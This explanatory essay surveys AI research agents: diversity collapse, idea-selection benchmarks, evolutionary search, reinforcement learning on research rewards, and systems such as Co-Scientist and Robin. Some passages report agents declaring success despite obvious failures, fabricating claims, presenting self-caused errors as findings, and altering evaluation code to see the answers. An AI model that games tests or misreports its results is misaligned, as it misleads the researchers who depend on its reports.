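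Software was poor at finding the sources. The 2024 system searched for existing papers that matched each proposal, but removed only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested similar checks on 480 proposals that GPT-4o had deliberately paraphrased from known papers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both recognised about 89% of the matches when the prompt included the original paper, but when they had to find it through an academic search engine, GPT-4o caught 69% and Claude 51%. Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding the right paper. On a smaller set of 36 proposals, the plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar caught none. Newer models with better search tools would probably catch more.

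### Newer systems

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, and newer models can run whole research projects. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a six-day test in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 began from the same starting point as two human teams working on open problems. The agent did a lot of engineering, but neither of its papers made substantive progress, and experts rejected both. In another study in the same survey, 10 of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed an automated review, but human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in some of the accepted work.

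A much larger test, *A Society of AI Scientists*, appeared in November 2026, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents working for 35 real laboratories wrote 936 papers. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, while the agents were supposed to do the research themselves, mostly experiments on small language models. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) described the agents' research as more rigorous than people's but with far fewer novel concepts.

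*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) makes both parts of that summary less certain. Two Gemini models rated papers by AI agents and 202 matched human preprints on a 10-point scale, without seeing the authors' names. The agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.39 points lower for novelty. Their higher overall score came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints in overall score.

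AI judges could also have missed a larger difference in novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with expert reviews. In the agent study, all 21 versions of AI judges that read only the text failed a simple check using text with scrambled words.

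A second comparison, on teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones (continual learning), found a much larger gap. According to Maier, 90% of 166 human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of 125 agent papers. Solutions that beat the strongest existing alternative appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent papers. However, major conferences had accepted all of the human papers, and conferences favour these kinds of contributions, whereas the agents' community gave negative results as much credit as positive ones. A fairer comparison would use all human submissions, including rejected ones.

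In most of their papers in this area, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and didn't propose a solution. They may have failed to follow up on ideas rather than lacked them. The agents also often misread their results. In 68% of 552 abstracts reporting null results, they treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. Agents once hit a usage limit and plotted the thousands of resulting errors as a "collapse" in models' ability to improve themselves.

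*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a similar mistake at Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own employees' work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Models in this October round could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

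The next round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest public models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

A model that relies on its first attempt can look as if its output diversity has collapsed, but the two problems have different remedies. If the model stopped after one mediocre idea, asking for five more may be enough, whereas if its outputs have collapsed, the next five will resemble the first. Epoch's findings don't show which problem occurred. Telling them apart would require comparing repeated attempts at the same research task.

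### Which failures diversity collapse could explain

Diversity collapse could make a model propose more ideas already in the literature. Take the earlier example of four families of explanation, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Suppose papers already cover the two most common families but not the other two. The base model then gives an unpublished explanation 20% of the time. If post-training squares the probabilities and rescales them, this falls to about 7%. In twenty answers, the biologist's chance of seeing at least one unpublished explanation falls from 99% to 76%. She could still identify an unpublished explanation among the answers if she could reliably discard the published ones, but literature checks often fail.

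Even a model whose output diversity hasn't collapsed can mistake an old idea for a new one if it has never come across the obscure paper that proposed it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, which describes research agents built with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, lists a bias towards training data among their recurring problems. That bias could come from pretraining, post-training or both. Researchers could test this by collecting ideas from a base model and its post-trained version, removing the incoherent ones and having experts search for sources. If collapse were the main cause, the base model's ideas should match earlier papers less often.

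Diversity collapse doesn't explain well why new ideas fail. In the execution study, ideas failed because their methods had too small an effect, cost too much or didn't beat an existing approach. A model needs knowledge and judgement to predict such problems, which more varied output would not provide. Collapse could do indirect harm by leaving fewer ideas to choose from, but only if someone can pick out the best ideas from a larger set.

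A good idea can fail because it is carried out badly. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, AI agents tried four machine learning ideas, and three failed during implementation or evaluation. The agents drifted from the plan when the work became difficult and declared success despite obvious failures. The execution study reduced this problem by having experienced researchers carry out the ideas. Its reviewers gave projects based on human ideas and those based on model ideas nearly equal scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

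Post-training might also contribute to the failure by teaching a model to write proposals that sound better than they are, because people usually rate answers for RLHF before anybody has tried them. The fall in scores after execution fits this explanation, but the study had no base model for comparison, so this remains a guess.

When people overlook a good idea that the model has already written down, the cause can be poor judgement but not collapse. There is plenty of evidence of poor judgement. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of their 2024 proposals into two groups, and the groups agreed 56% of the time on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter. Guessing would give 50%. The best AI judge agreed with the reviewers 53% of the time. Bao and colleagues found that scientists prefer ideas like their own, which could also make them reject unfamiliar ideas too quickly.

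In the follow-up, scores given before the experiments mostly predicted later scores poorly. For the model's ideas, excitement scores from before and after the experiments had a moderately negative correlation, so a laboratory that chose ideas by their early excitement scores would have passed over some that led to more exciting papers.

None of these studies can show how many good ideas the selection process rejected. Every model idea in the execution study had been chosen by the model's ranking or by a researcher, and nobody ran experiments on the thousands of others. To find out, researchers would have to carry out a random sample of rejected ideas alongside the selected ones. At about 100 hours per idea, that is a lot of work in most fields, though it can take very little in mathematics and programming, where a computer can test the ideas.

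## When variety helps research, and how well good ideas can be picked out

A longer list of different ideas is more likely to contain a good one, but a researcher benefits only if she tests it. The value of variety therefore depends on how many ideas she can test and how well she or a model can choose which ones to test.

### The arithmetic of choosing

Suppose the biologist now wants to make her bacteria easier to kill, and a model gives her twenty ideas. Each has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. If only three of the twenty ideas are distinct, the chance is $1-0.9^3$, or 27%.

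Post-training might also make each idea better. If each of the three ideas has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works rises to 66%. Each would need about a 50% chance to match the twenty, so when she can test everything, narrowing helps only if it makes each idea more than about five times as likely to work.

If she can run only one test and picks an idea at random, her chance of success is 10% with the long list and 30% with the short one. The other nineteen ideas on the long list don't help her. If she can run three tests, she can try every idea on the short list, which gives her a 66% chance of at least one success. She would need to test eleven ideas from the long list to exceed that chance.

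Good judgement can replace some of those tests. Suppose a judge labels every idea as promising or unpromising, and is equally accurate on ideas that would work and ideas that wouldn't. The biologist tests one idea chosen at random from those labelled promising, or from the full set if none are. The table shows her chance of success.

| Judge's accuracy | Twenty ideas at 10% each | Three ideas at 30% each |
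|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10% | 30% |
| 60% | 14% | 36% |
| 77% | 27% | 48% |
| 90% | 49% | 58% |
| 95% | 65% | 62% |
| 100% | 88% | 66% |

If only one idea can be tested, the long list is better only if the judge is right more than about 94% of the time. With a judge that is 77% accurate, choosing from the long list is still worse than picking blindly from the short one, because on average eighteen of the twenty ideas on the long list are bad, and the judge approves about four of those along with one or two good ones.

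Variety is therefore most useful when tests are cheap or good ideas can be picked out very reliably. When tests are expensive and selection is poor, researchers gain more from ideas that are better on average, even if there are fewer of them.

Cheap tests also have to be reliable. Suppose a test passes every good idea and 5% of bad ones. If the biologist tests all twenty ideas, about 31% of those that pass will be bad, compared with about 10% for the short list.

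The calculation is different for rival explanations of one result. Only one can be right, so their probabilities add up: three explanations at 10% each have a 30% chance of including the true one. Twenty explanations can't average more than 5% each, so a long list has to include some unlikely ones.

The example assumes that a narrower set of ideas is better on average. No study seems to have measured this for hypotheses from a base model and its post-trained version, but there is some evidence that unusual proposals are weaker. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature from before 2026, then compared them with papers that researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. Experts who reviewed a sample without knowing its origin gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas matched no human paper. The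 experts may have marked some ideas down for being unfamiliar, and they were rating plans without results. Still, the finding counts against the hope that a model's oddest ideas are mostly missed opportunities.

### Testing variety in machine learning competitions

Machine learning competitions are a good place to look for the benefits of variety, because an agent can try an idea and get a score within hours. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Meta, analysed 11,000 agent runs on MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent has 24 hours to build a model for each competition, and its medal rate is the share of attempts that score well enough for a medal by Kaggle's rules.

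The agents begin with up to five draft ideas, turn each into a program, and then debug and improve the programs. To measure diversity, the researchers recorded which type of model each draft planned to train, such as a neural network for images or a set of decision trees. They calculated the Shannon entropy of these types, which is higher when the drafts are spread more evenly over more types.

Agents with higher entropy tended to win more medals. But entropy is measured over a whole run across all the competitions, so an agent could apparently score high by using one type of model for every image task and another for every table of numbers. A second measure avoids this problem by counting the distinct model types among the first five drafts for a single task, and it also rose with the medal rate.

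The correlation could easily come from the strength of the underlying models. The agents in the better of the two clusters used o3, gpt-oss-120b or gpt-oss-20b, all OpenAI reasoning models, and averaged 3.5 distinct types per task. Those in the weaker cluster used Llama 4 Maverick, Devstral or CWM and averaged 2.8. A stronger model may both know more methods and write better code, in which case it would win more medals even if variety didn't help.

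The software around the AI model also affected how varied the drafts were. With o3 inside a program called AIDE, two types of model made up 70% of the drafts, while inside another program, AIRA-Greedy, it took four types to reach 68%. An agent's ideas can therefore lack variety because of its instructions and search procedure as well as its training.

To test whether variety causes success, the researchers changed the instructions of agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and ran them ten times on 22 of the competitions. Normally, the agent sees its earlier drafts and is told to try something different, starting with a very simple idea and moving on to more complex ones. For the low-diversity version, the researchers replaced the request for variety with a request for ideas similar to the earlier drafts, and removed the guidance on complexity. Agents used no more than two types of model on 40% of the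 tasks with the normal instructions and on 70% with the low-diversity ones. The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points for AIRA-Greedy and by 8.4 points for AIRA-MCTS, which uses a different search procedure.

The new instructions may have done harm in other ways. They dropped the guidance to start with a very simple idea, which usually gives an agent something that works to fall back on. Telling an agent to imitate earlier drafts could also lead it to repeat a plan that has already failed. A cleaner experiment would keep the guidance on complexity and change only the request for variety. Audran-Reiss and colleagues suggest going further by having one model propose the ideas and another carry them out.

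Changing the temperature had no effect on the medal rate. That isn't strong evidence against the benefit of variety, since a higher temperature often changes a model's wording more than its ideas.

About half the drop came from two competitions, which involved converting written English and Russian into the form a person would read aloud. The low-diversity agents kept trying to use a language model called T5 and running out of time. The normal agents also sometimes failed with T5, but they had other drafts to fall back on. Without these two competitions, the drop would have been only about three or four points.

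Variety helped here because an agent that couldn't carry out one plan might still carry out another. Suppose an agent can implement half of all approaches to a task. Its chance of producing something that works is 50% if five drafts all use the same approach, and 97% if each uses a different one. The approaches don't have to be original for this to help, and the alternatives to T5 were probably standard methods. The experiment therefore supports trying several different plans but gives little evidence about whether research needs rare ideas.

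Having varied plans to fall back on should help less as agents get better at programming. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to remain useful because it helps agents explore more of the possible solutions, but their experiment can't separate that benefit from the benefit of having fallbacks. The agents they tested are also well behind current ones, so the experiment is worth repeating with a model that rarely fails to implement its plans.

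### Choosing between research proposals

In most research, someone has to choose between ideas before any of them has been scored. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can do this for AI safety research. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and the model has to say which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 60%. The paper estimates that a human expert would score 77%.

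Ten safety researchers supplied the preferences. Each scored proposals alone, discussed disagreements with a partner and then revised the scores. Before discussion, they agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which they were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The 77% applies to these relatively clear cases, so experts would probably agree less often on an ordinary list of ideas.

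The discussions showed why experts disagree. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal.

Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence of skill. The benchmark tested nineteen models on 92 pairs, and if they had all guessed, the best would typically have scored about 60%. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest setting, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. Guessing alone would be unlikely to produce both increases, but both comparisons use the same 92 pairs, so they are not independent evidence.

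Doing well on other tests doesn't seem to guarantee a good score on this benchmark. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A single model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models.

Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to the question each proposal was meant to answer, despite instructions not to focus on it. This mattered most when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the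 prompt, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

A biologist who asks a model to choose between explanations of one result gives it proposals that answer the same question, so this weakness would affect her directly, though eighteen pairs are too few to estimate how much. The weakness is one of the easier ones to fix, since she can leave the question out or ask for a comparison on other grounds.

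A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time and access to earlier papers. A laboratory choosing a six-month project would spend longer than ten minutes.

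The more basic problem is that people's preferences are used as the right answers. Si and colleagues' follow-up study found that scores given before the experiments mostly predicted later scores poorly, so a model could disagree with the researchers and sometimes be right. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a narrower standard, testing whether models could tell which of 1,099 machine learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions, reviewers had considered methodologically sound. According to Zhong and colleagues' summary, the models rated unsound ideas as sound. The reviewers' judgements are also opinions, but they had read full papers with results. Together with the 53% to 61% accuracy of Bao and colleagues' automated judges on novelty, this suggests that current models belong near the top of the table above, where a long list of ideas is of little help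 to a laboratory that can test only one.

### Ranking hypotheses by their probability

A model might have useful information about a hypothesis that it doesn't express when someone asks for its opinion. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, tried to use this information directly. They took 1,323 papers from twelve disciplines, each with its real hypothesis and fifteen incorrect alternatives. They gave a model the background and research question, followed by one hypothesis at a time, and calculated how surprising the model found the text:

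$$S(h) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t \mid \text{background, question, earlier tokens}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th token of the hypothesis and $n$ is its length. The hypothesis with the lowest score ranks first. A second version uses the model's raw score for each token, before it becomes a probability.

Averaged over seven open models, both versions ranked the real hypothesis first about 33% of the time. GPT-5, which the researchers asked to rank the candidates in the ordinary way, did so 16.6% of the time, and guessing would give about 6%. The best result was 53.1%, from a Llama model with a billion parameters, but the researchers treat it as an upper bound because they picked it afterwards from fourteen combinations of model and method. They don't know why the raw scores improved results for some models and worsened them for others.

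The paper also understates GPT-5's performance. It reports that GPT-5 ranked the real hypothesis above an incorrect one in only 37.4% of comparisons, below chance. But GPT-5 had to list only its top five, and the calculation counts any hypothesis outside that list as losing to all fifteen others. If those hypotheses were spread evenly over the remaining places, the figure would be about 57%. The probability method would still do better, at 69% to 74% depending on the model.

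Some of that lead may come from the writing. Experts wrote the real hypotheses, which may read better than the incorrect ones, and models assign higher probability to fluent text. Memorization is less likely to explain the best results, since the papers date from 2024 or later and the training data of the two small Llama models ended in December 2023. Rajwal and colleagues also tested ordinary ranking with only one model and one prompt, so a better prompt might close some of the gap.

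The method has a more serious drawback for a researcher looking for unusual ideas. It ranks hypotheses by average log-probability per token, which Zhang and colleagues used to measure how typical a text is. A hypothesis that few people would propose will usually score poorly, even if it is true. Generating a varied list and then keeping the most probable items would therefore discard much of the variety. The method could still be useful for removing nonsense from a long list, provided that the researcher doesn't use it to choose the best hypothesis.

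### Choosing the next experiment

Models do much better when they choose experiments and see the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended machine learning problems, such as selecting training data or predicting human preferences. The model under test described experiments in words, and a separate agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and reported back, so that the tested models' programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours in total.

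Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best attempt on each was used for comparison. A model's "compute multiplier" is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. For example, if the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). On average, its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

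The comparison was fairly demanding for the models because it set a model's average over six runs against the best of several human attempts. The experts had also been paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading, though they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The size of the lead is uncertain because there were only eight problems. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, but its interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been less efficient than the experts.

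The multiplier mostly measures how quickly a model finds a good solution, so a model that rapidly found the obvious improvements and then ran out of ideas would also have a high multiplier. Among the strongest models of their time, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores, which measure how good the final solution is, have doubled only about every fifteen months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up.

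*TASTE* and *TasteVal* both claim to measure research taste, but models score close to chance on *TASTE* and higher than experts on *TasteVal*. One reason may be that models get feedback only in *TasteVal*. A model that picks the wrong experiment there loses an hour or two, but it learns something from the result and can choose differently next time. In *TASTE*, it chooses once and never sees the result. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems for *TasteVal* with quick feedback and solutions that are easy to check, and they acknowledge that this may overstate how far research taste has been automated.

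The two tests also define success differently. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that *TASTE* scores models against expert preferences, while their own test scores them against actual results. When experts disagree about whether novelty matters more than practicality, no experiment can show who is right, so a model that predicts results perfectly could still score badly on *TASTE*. *TasteVal* fixes the problem and the measure of success in advance, so the model never has to decide whether the problem is worth solving. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks may have given models a lot of practice at solving problems chosen for them and very little at choosing problems.

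A simple experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could stop a *TasteVal* run before its first experiment, show the model several possible experiments, ask which would improve the score most, and then run them all. If models chose well, their poor results on *TASTE* would probably be due more to what experts value than to an inability to predict what works. If they chose badly and improved only after seeing results, their advantage would come mainly from trial and error, and they would help someone whose experiments take months much less.

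## Systems that propose ideas, test them and try again

A model that is given the test results for its last idea has more information than one that is asked the same question again. The biologist got only three explanations from twenty separate conversations. If she tests one of them, reports that it failed and asks for another, she rules out one of the usual explanations and gives the model a fact it didn't have. Developers have built systems around this loop. Some of these systems have made discoveries, which challenges the claim that nothing else in research makes up for narrow output.

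### How the loop works

The loop is older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces it to Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam assigned probabilities to competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory machinery and updated the probabilities. A second robot, Eve, used a similar cycle to screen possible drugs.

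Many newer systems use a language model to run an evolutionary search. The model proposes a batch of ideas, and a program or an experiment scores them. Software stores the results and puts some of the better ideas into the next prompt for the model to combine or vary. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The model's weights don't change, so results from one round influence the model's ideas in the next only through the prompt.

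Selection can narrow a search even if the model's proposals are varied. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (Wang, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified search that repeatedly selects from a fixed pool of candidates without adding new ones. Suppose a candidate's chance of surviving each round is proportional to $e^{-\beta h}$, where $h$ is its error and $\beta$ sets how strict the selection is. After $n$ rounds, its share of the pool is proportional to $e^{-n\beta h}$. With $\beta = 1$ and two candidates that start out equally common but whose errors differ by 0.1, the better one is about 1.1 times as common after one round and about 150 times as common after fifty. The optimum of RLHF has the same exponential form, and adding rounds of selection has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty in RLHF.

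### Searching for better training methods

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, ran the loop on two problems in AI research. The first was to train a small language model from scratch to a fixed level of prediction error as quickly as possible. The second was to improve on GRPO when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for a fixed amount of time to solve mathematics problems. For both problems, the models proposing ideas started from a working program and could suggest anything from a changed setting to a new algorithm.

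A language model also turned each idea into code. It wrote ten versions of the changes in parallel, with up to two rounds of corrections, and the software ran the first version that fitted into the existing program. The researchers locked the code that measured performance because, several times during development, models had altered the program so that it could see the text it was supposed to predict.

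Each search began with a batch of new ideas, 80 for the first problem and 50 for the second. The software split each later batch in two. For the "exploit" part, the model received earlier ideas that had beaten the starting program and had to propose variants that combined their strengths. For the "explore" part, it received a random sample of earlier ideas and had to propose completely different ones. The split was even at first, and the share for exploration shrank in later rounds. The researchers ran ten rounds with each of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

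| | Accuracy on mathematics | Time to train the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human accuracy score comes from students in a Stanford course who were assigned the same task. The search's lead of 0.6 points means little, because both sides chose their best attempt using the same problems that produced the score. In the other task, the best human method was about nine times faster than the search's. The human method comes from a public leaderboard that dates to 2024, so people had much longer to build on each other's improvements.

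Both of the search's best results came from fairly conventional ideas. Sonnet found that a simpler update rule than GRPO's worked better, then tuned it in later rounds. The starting program already offered that rule as an option, so Si and colleagues count the winning idea as a change of settings. About 41% of Sonnet's ideas for this task only changed settings, compared with 4% of Opus's and 5% of GPT-5's. Opus and GPT-5 proposed many more new algorithms but reached only 61.6% and 60.0%. Opus won the speed task by combining changes to the model's architecture, tuned settings and a standard method of averaging the model's weights over the course of training.

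Feedback clearly helped. GPT-5 wrote 240 ideas for the speed task without seeing any results, and another 240 in three rounds of the search. The search was ahead from the second round onwards. But only Opus kept finding better ideas as the rounds went on, while Sonnet and GPT-5 soon stopped improving. They may have run out of different ideas, or lacked the knowledge to improve on the ones they had. Counting the distinct approaches in each round would help to separate these explanations.

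Automatic testing also rejected some ideas only because the code written for them failed. On the mathematics task, the code ran for 84% of Sonnet's ideas when Sonnet wrote it, but for 42% when GPT-5 did. About half of the ideas that could have worked would therefore have looked like failures if GPT-5 had written the code.

### Training on the same test results

Si and colleagues then used results from the same tests as the reward for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-30B, a reasoning model, with GRPO, using 128 ideas per round for the speed task and 256 for the mathematics task. The reward was accuracy in the mathematics task and one divided by the prediction error in the speed task. If an idea's code failed to run, the reward was 0.

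The average reward rose in both tasks, from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds in the speed task and from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds in the mathematics task, but the best idea in each round did not tend to improve. In the first round of the speed task, 51 of the 128 ideas proposed one of two simple changes, either swapping one method of rescaling the model's internal values for another or averaging the model's weights over training. By the last round, 119 of the 128 ideas proposed one of these changes.

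This is the most direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning can narrow the range of research ideas, as well as of stories and random numbers. It also shows how the narrowing can do harm, since a laboratory benefits more from one excellent idea than from many acceptable ones.

The reward explains much of it. The starting program had an error of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307. The best idea in the whole evolutionary search had an error of 3.141, which gives 0.318. That idea would have earned only 0.011 more than no improvement, while code that failed to run would have earned 0.307 less. The idea would have to run more than 96% of the time to earn as much on average as a safe change that only matched the starting program. The difference was smaller on the mathematics task, but an idea that reached 60% accuracy would still have to run 80% of the time to match the average reward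 of a safe idea with 48% accuracy.

In the first twenty rounds, code for the ideas that followed the longest chains of thought was consistently less likely to run than code for those that followed the shortest. The chains of thought then became much shorter as training went on, whereas R1-Zero's grew longer when DeepSeek trained it on mathematics. Si and colleagues suggest that longer thinking produced more complicated ideas, which the reward discouraged because their code broke more often.

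The rise in average reward from 0.194 to 0.246 is also weak evidence that the working ideas got better, because it could come entirely from more ideas running. If every working idea only matched the starting program, the average would rise this much when the share of ideas that ran went from 63% to 80%. The paper describes the same rise as a fall in average error from 5.150 to 4.066, but those figures are one divided by the average reward. That average includes a zero for every failure, so the error figures don't show how well the working ideas performed.

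The researchers tried three remedies on the mathematics task:

- They put ideas and results from the previous round into the prompt. This brought no clear improvement.
- They added a bonus for longer outputs, capped at 0.3. The chains of thought stopped shrinking, but the reward stopped rising.
- They penalised ideas that shared many words with ideas from the previous round. The ideas didn't become more similar to each other, but the reward rose no more than before.

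The researchers stopped all three runs early, so the results are weak evidence against the remedies. A model can also avoid the word penalty by describing the same idea in new words. None of the three removed the zero score for code that failed to run. Researchers could have the code repaired before scoring an idea, or leave failed runs out of the comparison. Objectives that reward the best sample in a group, instead of the average, would address the problem more directly.

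The study doesn't show that evolutionary search is generally better than reinforcement learning. The search used three of the strongest models of the time, while the reinforcement learning used Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model that already gave one of the two common ideas 40% of the time. A fairer test would also run the search with Qwen3-30B.

### Running a bold search beside a cautious one

Wang and colleagues' EvoDiverse tries to stop selection from narrowing the range of candidates by keeping two pools. In the "cold" pool, selection is strict and the prompt can ask the model to refine what already works. In the "hot" pool, weaker candidates often survive and the prompt can ask for unusual ones.

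The difficulty is in letting the pools share what they find. If the software simply moved candidates between them, most of those from the hot pool would score too low to survive in the cold one, and those from the cold pool would take over the hot one. EvoDiverse instead picks a candidate from each pool and swaps them with probability

$$A = \min\{1,\; e^{-\xi(\beta_1-\beta_2)(h_2-h_1)}\}.$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the errors of the cold and hot candidates, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how strict each pool is. If the hot candidate is better, the swap always happens. If its error is 0.5 higher and $\xi(\beta_1-\beta_2)$ is 2, the swap happens 37% of the time. The software adjusts $\xi$ during the run to keep the acceptance rate for swaps at roughly 30–50%.

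One test was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. Every method used the same model and could test up to 1,000 programs.

| Method | Best total of the radii | Diversity of programs |
|---|---|---|
| One pool | 2.499 | 0.61 |
| Two pools with frequent exchange | 2.425 | 0.48 |
| Two pools with no exchange | 2.411 | 0.76 |
| EvoDiverse | 2.546 | 0.78 |

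The two separate pools were nearly as varied as EvoDiverse but gave the worst result. Variety alone didn't help, because good ideas from one pool never reached the other.

The other results were mixed, despite the paper's claim of consistent improvement. In a search for molecules that might block a protein called JNK3, EvoDiverse kept about 90 sufficiently different candidates, compared with about 50 for an ordinary search, and its top ten scored an average of 0.74, compared with 0.66. For a second protein, its top ten scored 0.82, the same as the ordinary search, while two separate pools reached 0.85. Raising the language model's temperature gave the worst scores for both proteins. In a test on finding equations that fit scientific data, EvoDiverse was clearly more accurate in physics, scoring 0.41 against 0.30 for the next best method, but its measured diversity was only 0.305 against 0.294.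 Such a small gain in diversity may not explain the higher accuracy.

These searches needed many tests. The molecule search was allowed up to 10,000, all run by a program that predicts whether a molecule will work. Wang and colleagues point out that splitting a fixed number of tests among several pools leaves fewer for each. A biologist who can run only ten experiments would have five for each of two pools, which is probably too few for either search to make progress.

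### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist replaces most of the experiments in the loop with criticism from language models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that proposes hypotheses, another that reviews them, and a third that compares them in pairs and gives them chess-style ratings. Other agents improve the highest-rated hypotheses and group similar ones, which helps remove duplicates. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.0, a post-trained model. Laboratory tests came at the end, after scientists had chosen which hypotheses to test.

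The ratings rose steadily as the system spent more time on a problem. Since Gemini was also the judge, this shows mainly that Gemini found the later hypotheses more convincing. Human experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models from 1 (best) to 4 on eleven research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, which is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from a random order.

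The laboratory results are better evidence. The researchers asked the system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five drugs from its top thirty, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. Some of the five already had supporting evidence, and one had been through a clinical trial in leukaemia patients. The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Specialists picked three, of which one, KIRA6, worked. In one type of leukaemia cell, it worked at about an eighteenth of the dose that affected the non-cancerous comparison cells. Two of the other three types needed a higher dose than the comparison cells did, so the drug looks promising only for some forms of the disease.

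Co-Scientist also proposed targets for treating liver scarring. Scientists chose three, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. In another test, the system had to explain how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked answer was that these pieces use the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts. A research group had already reached that conclusion through experiments but had not yet published it.

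That last case closely resembles the biologist's problem, and the model got it right. But these successes don't show how varied the system's hypotheses were, or how much the specialists' choices contributed. To measure that contribution, the researchers would have to test some drugs the specialists had rejected and some the specialists had suggested without the system. Gottweis and colleagues warn that such systems could make research directions more alike.

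Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, used laboratory results to decide what to propose next. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's search for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After reading the literature, Robin proposed helping the cells behind the retina to clear away waste. People tested ten molecules it had selected, and Robin's analysis of the results identified one that blocks an enzyme called Rho-kinase. Robin then used those results to propose a second set of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma.

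Ripasudil blocks the same enzyme as the first molecule, so the second round refined the earlier finding rather than opening a new direction. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, some people called the idea obvious in retrospect. FutureHouse replied that, as far as the team knew, nobody else had proposed it, but agreed that it was not a "move 37", a reference to a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo.

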